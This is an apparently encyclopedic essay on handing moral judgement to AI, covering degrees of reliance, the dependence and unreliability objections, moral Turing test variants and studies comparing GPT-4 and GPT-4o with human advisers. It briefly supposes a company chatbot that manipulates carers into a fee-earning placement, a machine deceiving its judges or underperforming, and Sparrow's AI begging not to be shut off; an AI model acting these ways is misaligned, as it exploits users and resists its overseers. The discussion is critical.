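# Delegating Moral Judgement to Machines: Dependence, Reliability and the Moral Turing Test

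## What it means to hand a moral judgement to a machine

Handing a moral judgement to a machine can range from asking a chatbot for advice about a personal dilemma to letting a program decide the matter and act on its decision. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the practice for half a century, and for most of that time the machines they discussed did not yet exist. People now turn mostly to language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of 900 million weekly users in early 2026 for ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot of this kind.

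It is harder to say how many of those users ask moral questions. Surveys and usage data collected in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) suggest that up to 20% of language-model users regularly ask for personal advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot from March and April 2026, and found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in roughly 6% of them. OpenAI's category of "self-expression", which includes relationship advice, personal reflection and casual chat, makes up 9% of ChatGPT messages, according to Newsday.

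None of these figures measures the number of moral questions. Anthropic's classifier had an "ethics" topic, but it filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and 76% went to health, career, relationships or money. Those conversations probably include many moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague who falsifies expenses, which is also a career question.

Zheng and colleagues asked a total of 695 Americans directly about moral advice in two surveys. People who more often asked friends, family and other human sources for moral advice also asked chatbots more often. This is consistent with people using chatbots in addition to human advisers, though a survey taken at one moment can't show whether chatbots later replace those advisers.

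### Five degrees of reliance

Suppose a woman with a job and a teenage son is also looking after her father in her own house. He is eighty-four, has dementia and has fallen twice this winter. Years ago he made her promise never to put him in a home. A care home nearby has a free room, and she has to answer by Friday. She opens a chatbot, which she might use in at least five ways.

1. **She asks for facts.** What do the homes in the area charge? How often do people at his stage of dementia fall, and how do they fare in the first months after a move? The moral question stays entirely with her.
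2. **She asks for arguments.** The machine sets out the case for moving him and the case for keeping him at home, perhaps including something she had missed, such as what her exhaustion is doing to her son.
3. **She asks for a verdict and weighs it.** The machine answers that he should move. She reads its reasons, thinks they give the promise too little weight, and either comes round or doesn't.
4. **She takes the verdict on trust.** The machine answers that he should move, and she now believes that moving him is right, because that was the answer.
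5. **She lets the machine decide and act.** She gives a program access to her email and her father's bank account and tells it to do whatever is right for him. It accepts the room, pays the deposit and books the transport.

*Moral advice* is a recommendation or an argument about what is right, which the person asking may accept or reject. The daughter gets moral advice when she asks for arguments, or when she asks for a verdict and weighs it. *Moral deference* is believing a moral claim because an adviser says so, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. The daughter defers when she takes the verdict on trust. *Moral delegation* is letting another agent or a machine make the moral decision and act on it, as she does when she lets the program book the transport.

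Asking for facts falls outside all three, and hardly anyone objects to it. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) gives the example of someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody disputes that she may trust a friend about whether animals can suffer. She may also take moral advice, provided she assesses it critically. But many people find it odd for her to believe that eating animals is wrong just because her friend says so.

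Whether a person is taking a machine's advice or deferring to it depends on why they hold the resulting belief, so the machine's wording doesn't settle the question. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell, 2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions, and defines deference by what sustains a belief once a person has it. If the daughter reads the verdict, sees why it is right and now holds the view for those reasons, she has not deferred, even though the machine prompted her belief. A rough check is whether she would abandon the view if the company announced the next morning that a fault had scrambled the previous day's answers. If she would, her belief depended on the machine.

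Howell also separated deferring in belief from deferring in action. The daughter might accept the room because the machine recommended it, without having her own view on whether that is right. Moral deference, as defined above, covers only belief, so her case falls between deference and delegation. The machine has in effect made the choice, but she is the one who signs. Researchers who record only what people choose after hearing advice cannot tell her apart from someone the advice has convinced.

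Deference in belief comes in kinds as well, which Howell thought increasingly troubling in the order he gave them:

- *Empirical* deference is a moral belief taken on trust because the adviser knows more about the non-moral facts. The daughter concludes that a move would be wrong because the machine knows, and she doesn't, how badly such moves tend to go.
- *Derivative* deference leaves the values with the person asking and the weighing to the adviser. She tells the machine that she cares about her promise and about her father's safety, and asks which should win. Howell's own example is a priest who works as a "moral calculator" on values that he and the believer share.
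- *Foundational* deference takes the value itself from the adviser. She comes away believing, on the machine's word alone, that grown children owe their parents no care they did not freely agree to give, which she had never thought before.

In an unclear middle case, a person knows that the adviser is using her values but not which ones, or how it has weighed them. Someone who types a two-line question into a chatbot may not even know whether the answer draws on her values.

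A definition of delegation should also exclude the many machines that operate close to moral decisions without making any. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls and detects signs of a heart attack in the caller's speech and breathing. Lives depend on Corti, but it passes its finding to a human operator, who decides what to do and carries the responsibility. Corti supplies facts, like the chatbot that tells the daughter how often people fall.

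### From Weizenbaum to the general chatbot

The best-known early warning came from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. ELIZA scanned a typed sentence for keywords and turned it into a reply, usually a question. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. *The Limits of Computation* recounts that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

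In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that some tasks should not be given to computers, even if computers can do them. He allowed that a computer could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. It might even reach correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Just Tech's summary of the book contrasts deciding, which is computation and can therefore be programmed, with choosing, which comes from judgement and draws on things that resist calculation, such as emotion. On this view, a program could produce an output about the care home, but it could not choose in the daughter's place. Weizenbaum had already raised another worry in 1972, that if no human answers for a machine's output, nobody has a basis for challenging it.

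Other researchers did the opposite and tried to put ethics into machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins trace the term "machine ethics" to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop, and researchers held a symposium on the field in 2005. Early machine ethics programs were openly based on moral philosophy, and two philosophical theories recur in later experiments on language models.

According to *utilitarianism*, the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest balance of happiness over unhappiness, counting everyone affected equally. According to *deontology*, duties and rights require or forbid some acts, even when breaking a duty would lead to a better outcome. The standard test case is killing one person to save five, which is right on a simple utilitarian calculation but which most deontologists forbid. In the care home case, a deontologist will want to know what the daughter's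 promise binds her to, while a utilitarian will want to know how each choice would affect everyone's lives.

Utilitarianism looks the easier of the two to program, and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and two computer scientists began there. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe JEREMY, a program named in the spirit of Jeremy Bentham's "moral arithmetic". For each person an action affects, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely it is, which the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. With invented but plausible estimates, the daughter's case comes out like this:

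| Action | Father | Daughter | Son | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move him | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Keep him at home | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.8 |

JEREMY would recommend the move. The table does not include the promise, which could affect the recommendation only through how it makes somebody feel.

Anderson and colleagues thought such a theory leaves out too much, and turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross listed seven duties, among them keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm, each of which binds a person unless a stronger duty overrides it. He gave no procedure for telling which duty is stronger in a given case. Their second program, MedEthEx, learned such a procedure from examples of a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal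 or try again to change the patient's mind. The researchers scored both options on three duties (avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy). In one case, a patient with a life-threatening infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the right answer, on the consensus view the researchers relied on, is to accept his decision. From four of the 18 possible cases, the program derived a rule that covered the other 14.

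The team started with advisers partly because people would still make the decision. An adviser could also hand a case back to its user when ethicists disagree about it. The team planned to move on to machines that act as moral agents themselves, which it expected to be more controversial.

The next programs covered far more ground than MedEthEx, which had a rule for one medical dilemma. Delphi, which researchers released in October 2021, used machine learning to judge everyday situations, and users could type in any action and get a verdict. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that it judged "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. ChatGPT followed in 2022, though it was not built specifically for ethics. The full journal account of Delphi, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025),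 reports that millions of people were by then relying on chatbots and similar systems as decision aids.

A general chatbot produces its moral answers differently from JEREMY or MedEthEx. Its developers first train a model to predict how text continues, which exposes it to an enormous amount of moral writing, from scripture to advice columns. They then train it further towards the behaviour they want. Anthropic, for instance, had one copy of Claude grade another's answers to relationship questions against a written statement of how Claude should behave. The resulting chatbot can discuss the care home at any length and from any side, and can answer follow-up questions, but it has no short table of scores or single learned rule for the daughter to inspect. An *artificial moral advisor* is any system built or used to give people moral advice, so a chatbot becomes one when she asks it about her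 father.

### The two objections

Two objections to all this come up again and again. The first is about what reliance does to people.

**The dependence objection**

- D1. People who can get moral answers from a machine will take them.
- D2. People keep up their moral judgement by using it.
- D3. So the moral judgement of people who rely on machines will decline.
- D4. That decline matters even if the machine's answers are good.

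D1 and D2 are claims about human behaviour and psychology, and experiments can bear on both. D3, which is meant to follow from them, predicts *moral deskilling*, which is losing the ability to make moral judgements through lack of practice. D4 is a claim about value, and no experiment alone could establish it. Suppose the chatbot was right about the care home. A year later her father stops eating, the doctors ask her about a feeding tube, and she has no idea how to think about it without the chatbot. This is *dependence*, being unable or unwilling to make a judgement without the machine. The definition includes unwillingness because a person can lose the habit of judging long before she loses the ability.

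**The unreliability objection**

- U1. A machine is fit to solve moral problems only if it can pass a moral Turing test, which it does if judges cannot tell its moral answers from a human's.
- U2. Machines cannot pass such a test.
- U3. So machines are unfit to solve moral problems.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject U1 or U2. U1 sets a standard that needs its own defence. It makes passing necessary for fitness but not sufficient, so a machine that passed would escape this objection but might still be unfit. U2 is a claim about what machines can do. If it covers only present systems, the next model could make it false. Test results can't show that it holds for every possible machine, so that broader reading needs a different kind of argument.

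Better machines would weaken the objection about unreliability, but they might well strengthen the objection about dependence, since people have more reason to rely on an adviser that is usually right. Weizenbaum was prepared to grant that the machine's answers were correct, but he objected to giving it the task whether or not anyone's judgement deteriorated as a result.

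## The moral Turing test: what it measures and what passing would show

The test in premise U1 is based on a game that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and proposed the game as a replacement. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. Sparrow's *The Turing Triage Test* (2004) points out that the machine strictly has to be as good as a man at pretending to be a woman, though later writers mostly ignore this requirement. In the version most people now have in mind, the interrogator converses with one human and one machine and tries to pick out the machine. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance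 of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted Turing's game to morality in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). Their reason was much like Turing's. A utilitarian and a deontologist may never agree on what makes a machine moral, but they can agree on whether judges could tell its answers from a person's. Stahl's *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004) quotes their proposal to restrict the conversation to moral questions and count the machine as a moral agent if the interrogators cannot identify it with better than chance accuracy.

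That rule makes passing the test sufficient for being a moral agent, whereas U1 makes passing necessary for being fit for moral problems. Anyone who holds U1 therefore needs an argument that the original proposal does not supply.

### Three versions of the test

Allen and his co-authors saw difficulties in their own proposal, including that a conversation mainly shows how well a machine talks about morality. Antipov (2025) reports in *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI* that they thought a deontologist might accept a test of moral reasoning, but people with other moral views might not. A utilitarian, for instance, will want to know what the machine does and what happens as a result.

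They therefore considered a second version, in which the judge reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine. The experimenter removes any detail that would identify the machine. Suppose two agents each had to move an old man with dementia into a care home. One moved him while he was drowsy and explained afterwards. The other told him two days before, took him to see the room and let him choose which armchair to bring. The judge has to say which agent was the machine.

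This version is also flawed, because a machine could fail by behaving better than people. If machines always took the old man to see the room and people often didn't, judges would soon learn to tell them apart. In the third version, the *comparative moral Turing test*, the judge instead says which of the two agents is less moral. The machine passes if judges do not pick it significantly more often than they pick the human. Researchers now also apply this idea to moral answers, where the machine passes if judges rate its answers at least as good as a human's.

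A machine could pass the comparative version on its total score by behaving slightly better than people in ninety-nine cases, even if it behaved monstrously in the hundredth. The result also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* (2021) sets a low bar, the moral judgement of children of about ten. It reports a survey of 422 South Korean schoolchildren about Aimer, a fictional household robot. A boy with tooth decay tells Aimer to fetch him sweets, and it does. His family disapprove. The next day he tells it to fetch sweets again, and then to take some from the girl next door. The children said what they would do in Aimer's place and chose between reasons, such as that stealing is wrong or that the family doesn't want the boy to eat sweets. A future healthcare robot would pass if it responded much as the children did, but that would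 not show that it was fit to advise a woman about her father's care.

### How many judgements?

"Better than chance" sounds like a fixed standard, but how hard it is to meet depends on how many judgements the experimenters collect. Suppose judges see one human answer and one machine answer at a time, and pick out the machine 58% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. To see whether the difference could be luck, a statistician divides it by the amount that guessing typically varies:

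z = (share correct − 0.5) ÷ (0.5 ÷ √n)

Here n is the number of judgements. By convention, a result counts as different from chance if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about one time in twenty when everyone is guessing.

- With 100 judgements, guessing gives 50 correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The judges got 58, so z = 1.6. That is within chance, and the machine passes.
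- With 1,000 judgements, guessing gives 500 correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The judges got 580, so z = 5.1. That is far outside chance, and the machine fails.

The machine was equally easy to spot both times. A machine that judges identify 58% of the time starts to fail at about 150 judgements. One that they identify only 51% of the time would start to fail at about 9,600, even though no one talking to it would notice so small a difference. These figures assume that each judgement is independent, but ten judgements from the same person usually carry less information than ten from different people, because one observant judge can get all ten right.

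Readers learn very little from a bare report that a machine passed or failed. Giving the range of identification rates that fit the data helps. If judges identify the machine correctly 58% of the time, the 95% range runs from about 48% to 68% with 100 judgements, and from about 55% to 61% with 1,000. The smaller experiment cannot rule out that judges would spot the machine two times in three. It would be better still to decide beforehand what level of detectability matters, say anything above 60%, and then collect enough judgements to tell whether the true rate is below that.

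The comparative test has the same weakness, which in this case favours the machine. If judges make 20 comparisons and call the machine less moral in 13 of them, z is only 1.3 and the machine passes. That result is weak evidence that its conduct is as good as a person's.

### Two relatives with similar names

Two other tests are named after Turing but measure something else. Anderson and Anderson, who had earlier worked on JEREMY and MedEthEx, built GenEth, a program that works out ethical principles through dialogue with ethicists. The ethicists supply cases and say which action is preferable, and the program looks for a principle that fits all the cases. The Andersons checked the principles with what *GenEth* calls an "ethical Turing test", which compares the judgements the principles produce with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about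 88%.

This test measures how often a program agrees with experts. Nobody has to guess who is a machine, and a program can do well without being able to converse. Agreement with experts is closer to what a person wants from an adviser, but the 88% is hard to interpret without knowing how often ethicists agree with one another on the same questions. If they agree 90% of the time, the program is nearly as good as another ethicist, but if they agree 99% of the time, it makes many mistakes that they would not.

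Sparrow's *Turing triage test* concerns whether a machine matters morally, not how well it judges. He imagines a senior doctor in a hospital that has lost most of its power and must choose which of two patients to keep alive, because there isn't enough electricity for both. When the power drops further, she can save either the remaining patient or the hospital's artificial intelligence, which can converse like a person and is begging her not to switch it off. Sparrow holds that machines will have the moral standing of persons when the second choice is the same kind of dilemma as the first.

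Sparrow argues that many philosophers are committed to expecting machines to pass. If being a person consists in capacities such as reasoning, self-awareness and having long-term projects, engineers could in principle build machines with more of each than any human has. A doctor choosing between saving a machine and saving a human patient would then eventually be obliged to save the machine every time. Sparrow finds this conclusion absurd and so rejects that account of persons. He prefers an account on which a person is a being for whom remorse, grief and sympathy make sense, and he thinks those responses depend on an expressive face and a living body. Whether a machine has moral standing doesn't settle whether people should take its advice, since a patient in a coma has full moral standing but can't advise anybody.

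| Test | What happens | The machine passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Turing test | Judges discuss moral questions with a human and a machine | They cannot pick out the machine with better than chance accuracy |
| Version with actions | Judges read paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did | They cannot pick out the machine with better than chance accuracy |
| Comparative moral Turing test | Judges say which of the two is less moral | They do not pick the machine significantly more often than the human |
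| Ethical Turing test (Anderson and Anderson) | Ethicists and a program judge the same cases | Its judgements agree with theirs |
| Turing triage test (Sparrow) | Someone must choose between saving a machine and saving a human | The choice is the same kind of dilemma as one between two humans |

### Must a fit machine pass?

One possible machine that is fit for moral problems but can't pass the first test in the table would refute U1.

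Whether such a machine could exist depends partly on what "fit" means. A reasonable reading is that a fit machine has *moral competence*, the ability to notice morally relevant facts, weigh them and reach a judgement for the right reasons, in new cases as well as familiar ones. Suppose a machine is unusually competent in this sense. The daughter from the care home example tells it about her father, her son and her promise. It asks what her father thought he was ruling out when he made her promise, since he may have been picturing the home where his own mother died. It also asks whether he can still say what he wants on a good morning. It notices that she has left herself out of her account. When she corrects it, it changes its view by as much as the correction warrants, and it is equally careful at any hour.

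Judges would pick out this machine nearly every time, because hardly any human adviser is so patient and thorough. It would therefore fail the moral Turing test and be unfit under U1, even though every trait that gave it away is a reason to ask its advice. The case is plausible. Antipov cites an American experiment whose authors suspected that a language model's perceived superiority had helped people identify it.

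A defender of U1 might answer that advice can be too good. Antipov notes that an autonomous system's reasoning may strike people as too ideal or workable only in theory. If the machine told the daughter to spend three hours every evening in calm discussion with her father, she would be right to ignore it. But that advice is bad because it ignores how tired she is, which a competent adviser would have noticed, and she could fairly make the same complaint if it came from a priest.

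A subtler reply is that U1 requires only that the machine *can* pass, and a machine this capable presumably could if it tried, by being a little impatient, forgetting a detail and overstating its case. Turing expected a machine in his game to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since a player who was too quick and accurate would give itself away. But this reply saves U1 only by making the ability to pretend part of being fit for moral problems, and it is hard to see why it should be. Suppose the developers had built the wise machine so that it never pretends to be human. As Antipov points out, a judge may ask "Are you a machine?", which is not a moral question, though the answer will be honest or dishonest. This machine would say yes and fail, but it would be odd to call it unfit to advise on moral questions because it would not lie.

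Narrow programs are a more ordinary counterexample. Any judge would identify MedEthEx as a machine by asking a second question, but its fitness for the one dilemma it handled depended on whether its rule was right.

Stahl doubts that every human would pass the test, since one observer may approve of what another finds immoral, and some people whom everyone considers decent argue badly. If judges mistook a shy, literal-minded nurse for a computer, nobody would conclude that she was unfit to make moral decisions on her ward.

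U1 is therefore false as it stands. There is something sensible near it, though. Some machines fail *because* their answers are worse than a person's: they miss the promise, or recommend the cheapest home without asking about the father. That kind of failure does count against them. The premise could be amended to read:

- **U1\*.** A machine is fit to solve moral problems only if its moral answers are at least as good as those of a competent human.

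The wise machine satisfies U1\*, which is roughly the standard of the comparative test, except that it compares the machine with a competent human rather than whichever human happened to be in the experiment. But U1\* concerns how good the answers actually are, and the test only records judges' opinions of them, which can be wrong. If the comparative test had been run in a slaveholding society, with slaveholders as judges, a machine that condemned slavery would have repeatedly lost to humans who defended it. Replacing ordinary judges with ethicists, as the Andersons did, may reduce this problem, but ethicists have also shared the errors of their times.

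### Can an unfit machine pass?

Another hypothetical machine fails people in a different way. The company that owns the local care homes runs a free advice chatbot and earns a fee for every new resident. The chatbot has learned from thousands of conversations what comforts exhausted carers and what makes them sign. Judges who talk to it about duty and family find it warm, thoughtful and a bit rambling, and they take it for a person about half the time, so it passes the test. It may also pass the comparative test, in which judges compare its answers with those of ordinary people. The daughter then talks to it, and by Thursday her father has a room in one of the company's homes.

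This machine doesn't refute U1, which makes passing necessary but not sufficient. It does show how little would follow if U2 were false. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, go further and argue that imitation is the wrong basis for any moral evaluation of a machine. They see three dangers: a machine may pass by deceiving its judges, it may pass with inadequate reasoning because the judges see only its output, and it may perform below its ability, as the wise machine would have to.

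They propose *verification* in place of the test. Designers would make the system's decision-making transparent and have it explicitly represent the norms it follows, so that people could check in advance that its reasoning will reliably lead to the right behaviour. For the care home chatbot, a transcript of a kind and sensible conversation would no longer be enough. An inspector would look for what makes the chatbot favour a move, and would find that it is the fee.

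Verification works well for the older programs. Anyone can check JEREMY's arithmetic and see that it gives promises no weight of their own. But checking that a system follows its norms does not show that the norms are good, so somebody still has to judge them. Verification is much harder with language models, which have no explicit norms to inspect. Someone who accepted only verified systems would have to reject nearly every machine that people now ask for moral advice, including any that give good advice. That policy may be right for a machine that controls a father's bank account, but it seems too strict for one that sends his daughter a list of considerations, because she can check those herself.

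The same difference between advising and acting underlies an objection by Thomas and Hussain (2023), who distinguish attributing moral predicates from performing moral actions in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*. Someone can be very good at saying that it was right of Mr X to help Mr Y, and never help anyone. They argue that the moral Turing test examines only the first ability, and that the version using descriptions of actions has the same problem, because a description of an action is not the action.

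They are right about the conversational version. Their criticism of the version that uses descriptions is weaker, because in Allen and his co-authors' proposal the descriptions report what the machine actually did. The judges learn about conduct second-hand, as juries and historians do. How much the objection matters depends on what people want the machine for. If the daughter only wants arguments, the machine mainly needs to talk well about morality, which it can do without ever helping anyone move house. If she lets a program accept the room and pay the deposit, she needs evidence about what it does when nobody is testing it. Stahl similarly argues that even convincing the judges would show little about the morality of a machine's actions.

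### Does passing require understanding?

Stahl thought it improbable that a computer would pass the moral Turing test "any time soon", mainly because moral judgement needs information, which he defines as data with meaning. In his example, someone pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. Whether that was wrong depends on further facts, such as whether a reckless skater was about to hit her, she had asked for the push, a passing bird had startled the person, or he wanted her to land in front of a lorry. Any situation contains endless facts, and Stahl says that no algorithm settles in advance which of them are relevant. Humans can tell because they grow up sharing a life with other people, and learn what words and actions mean by taking part in it. Computers have no such life, so they process data without grasping its meaning.

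He limited this to the computers of his day. He also conceded that the moral test differs little from the ordinary Turing test, and that there was no good reason to think a machine that passed the ordinary test could not pass the moral one. In March 2025, researchers announced that a language model had passed the ordinary test, according to Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status*.

Stahl was wrong about either what meaning requires or what passing the test requires. Perhaps a machine can learn the meaning of moral situations from text alone, without a body or a childhood. Or perhaps it can pass without grasping meaning, in which case the test can't detect *moral understanding*, a grasp of why something is right or wrong that lets a person explain it and apply it to new cases. The test alone can't show which view is right, because a machine that understands and a machine that imitates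 understanding perfectly would get the same score. Researchers would need other evidence. For example, they could start with Stahl's case of the old lady and check whether a model's judgement changes when they alter a relevant fact and stays the same when they alter an irrelevant one.

### Bohn and Proudfoot on whether passing is enough

*The Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2024) is the most direct recent defence of the test. It argues that the test is a good test of sufficiency, meaning that an artificial intelligence that passes acts morally. Antipov takes "acting morally" here to mean being able to be a moral agent, with enough autonomy to choose an action that counts as moral. A machine that failed might still act morally, so Bohn's position is compatible with rejecting U1.

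The appeal of a behavioural test like this goes back to Turing. He observed that someone who demanded direct proof of thinking would have to doubt that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Moral judgement is similar. The daughter cannot look inside her neighbour's head, so she judges that he is a decent man by what he says and does over the years. If behaviour is enough for him, it seems arbitrary to demand more of a machine that behaves in the same way.

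But the neighbour grew up as she did, he has been kind when it required sacrifice, and nobody designed him to seem decent. None of this need be true of a machine in a short typed exchange. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written extensively about Turing, replied to Bohn in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024). According to Antipov, she objects that the moral Turing test is open to false positives, because a machine may pass when its programmer is cunning or the judge is gullible. *And once AI finally beats the Turing test, then what?* (2024) similarly argues that passing the ordinary test depends more on the minds of the people running it than on the machine. The emotional involvement of ELIZA's users is an early example.

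Proudfoot's earlier work on Turing helps to explain why gullibility might matter more in the moral case. In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, she rejects two common interpretations of the original game, the behaviourist view that thinking is just behaving in the right way and the inductive view that such behaviour is good evidence of thinking. She reads Turing as holding that intelligence is *response-dependent*, meaning that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, examines this reading, on which Turing's criterion concerns what appears intelligent to an average interrogator.

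Colour is the usual comparison. On one view, a tomato is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light, and it makes little sense to ask whether all of them might be wrong. If intelligence is like that, an ordinary interrogator's impression largely settles whether a machine is intelligent. Acting morally doesn't seem to be like that, because a confidence trickster may look honest to every normal person who meets him under normal conditions and still be dishonest. A test that relies on appearances might therefore be defensible for intelligence but fail for morality, even if the judges are equally careful in both.

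*In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025), Bohn's three-page reply to Proudfoot, defends the test again. According to Antipov, Bohn holds that the test concerns artificial rather than natural morality. Antipov explains artificial morality as human morality reduced to machine-readable form, by formalising moral rules and turning moral principles into procedures. This distinction helps against critics who say that a passing machine lacks conscience or feeling, since the test isn't meant to detect either. It helps less against false positives, because a gullible judge can be wrong about whether a machine follows moral rules as well as about whether it has a conscience. The care home chatbot, for example, passed even though it doesn't have artificial morality either.

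### Passing as evidence

Someone who accepts that passing the test is neither a requirement for fitness nor proof of it might still treat passing as evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often fit machines pass than unfit ones. Suppose that a machine is as likely to be fit as unfit before it is tested, and that fit machines pass 90% of the time. Most of the fit machines that fail are like the wise one.

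This example assumes that half the machines tested are fit and that 90% of fit machines pass. If only 5% of unfit machines pass, 90 of every 95 passes come from fit machines, so passing raises the probability that a machine is fit from 50% to about 95%. If 80% of unfit machines pass, 90 of every 170 passes come from fit machines, and the probability rises only to about 53%.

The numbers are invented, but something like the first case may have been reasonable in 2000. Programs then could hardly hold a conversation, and one that could discuss a broken promise convincingly for an hour would have needed abilities that no one knew how to fake. The first stage of a language model's training, however, optimises for something close to sounding like a person, so a model may discuss a broken promise convincingly even if its moral judgement is poor. As machines get better at imitating human writing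 in general, their ability to imitate moral writing becomes weaker evidence of moral competence.

Failing the moral Turing test has also become less informative. A judge may recognise a machine by its punctuation, the length of its answers or its habit of listing every consideration, none of which bears on whether its moral judgement was right. Experimenters who want to learn about moral competence therefore need to find out how judges identified the machine, and to ask them separately which answer was better.

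## How language models have done on moral Turing tests

Premise U2 is that machines cannot pass a moral Turing test. For more than twenty years after Allen and his co-authors proposed the test, hardly anyone checked. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) made what was, to their knowledge, the first systematic attempt in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They tested GPT-4, then the most powerful model behind ChatGPT. The same judges said which of two moral answers was better and, later, which one a machine had written.

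### GPT-4 against undergraduates

The human answers came from 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course. They read ten short descriptions of bad behaviour and explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters chose the best student answer for each act. The researchers asked GPT-4 the same question about each act, with a limit of 600 characters, and kept its first reply.

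The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working man "just to feed his addiction". GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm".

The judges were American adults who matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The abstract gives their number as 299, but the analysis covers 286. They first compared the ten pairs without knowing that a machine had written any of the answers, and answered ten questions about each pair, such as which responder was more virtuous. When the researchers asked who had written the answers, only seven judges suggested a machine.

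GPT-4 did better on seven of the ten questions: intelligence, rationality, trustworthiness, virtue, fairness, being a better person, and which answer the judges agreed with. The differences on compassion, emotionality and bias were not significant. GPT-4 therefore passed under the rule for the comparative test.

GPT-4's lead was consistent but fairly narrow. For each question, Aharoni and colleagues counted the pairs in which a judge preferred the student and subtracted those in which the judge preferred GPT-4, so scores could range from −10 to 10. The average score for agreement was −2.1, close to the −2 of a judge who sided with GPT-4 six times and the student four times.

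The researchers then told the judges that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. They had predicted that the judges would do no better than chance, but the judges chose correctly about 71% of the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test.

GPT-4 passed in a scenario where someone set a fire and failed in one where someone shot a dog. Of the 286 judges, 166 identified its answer about the fire and 168 identified its answer about the dog. The researchers used a stricter threshold than usual because they were running ten tests, and it happened to fall between these two results.

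Aharoni and colleagues suggest that judges may have identified GPT-4 because it seemed better than a person, but their data give this little support. The judges preferred GPT-4 more strongly on the moral offences than on the breaches of convention, so if quality was the clue, they should have identified it more often on the moral offences. In fact, they identified it slightly less often there, at 70% against 73%.

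The judges themselves mostly cited plainer clues, with about 70% mentioning word choice and the same share mentioning length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. But the judges gave these explanations after learning that a machine was involved, so the explanations may not describe what guided their choices.

This failure is also weak evidence for U2, which is about what machines *can* do, because nobody asked GPT-4 to pass for a student, as Turing's game would have required.

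### GPT-4o against a newspaper ethicist

Even the best answers from 68 undergraduates are a modest standard for moral advice. Dillion and colleagues at the University of North Carolina and the Allen Institute for AI set a higher one in work published in 2025.

Their first study still compared a model with ordinary people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, and by other participants. The raters found the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful.

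The second study compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. As with the undergraduates, the models in both studies passed the comparative test but failed the original one, because people often recognised the machine's text.

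But Appiah's columns are public, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of them. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using twenty dilemmas that the newspaper printed after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. Their judges were 100 paid online participants, 69 business students and 17 ethics experts (mostly academics, the rest clergy).

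Some of these judges rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of Appiah's and GPT-4's advice did not differ significantly. Others saw both pieces of advice and picked GPT-4's as the more useful one 57% of the time.

| Judges | Share of choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Online participants | 59.6% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |

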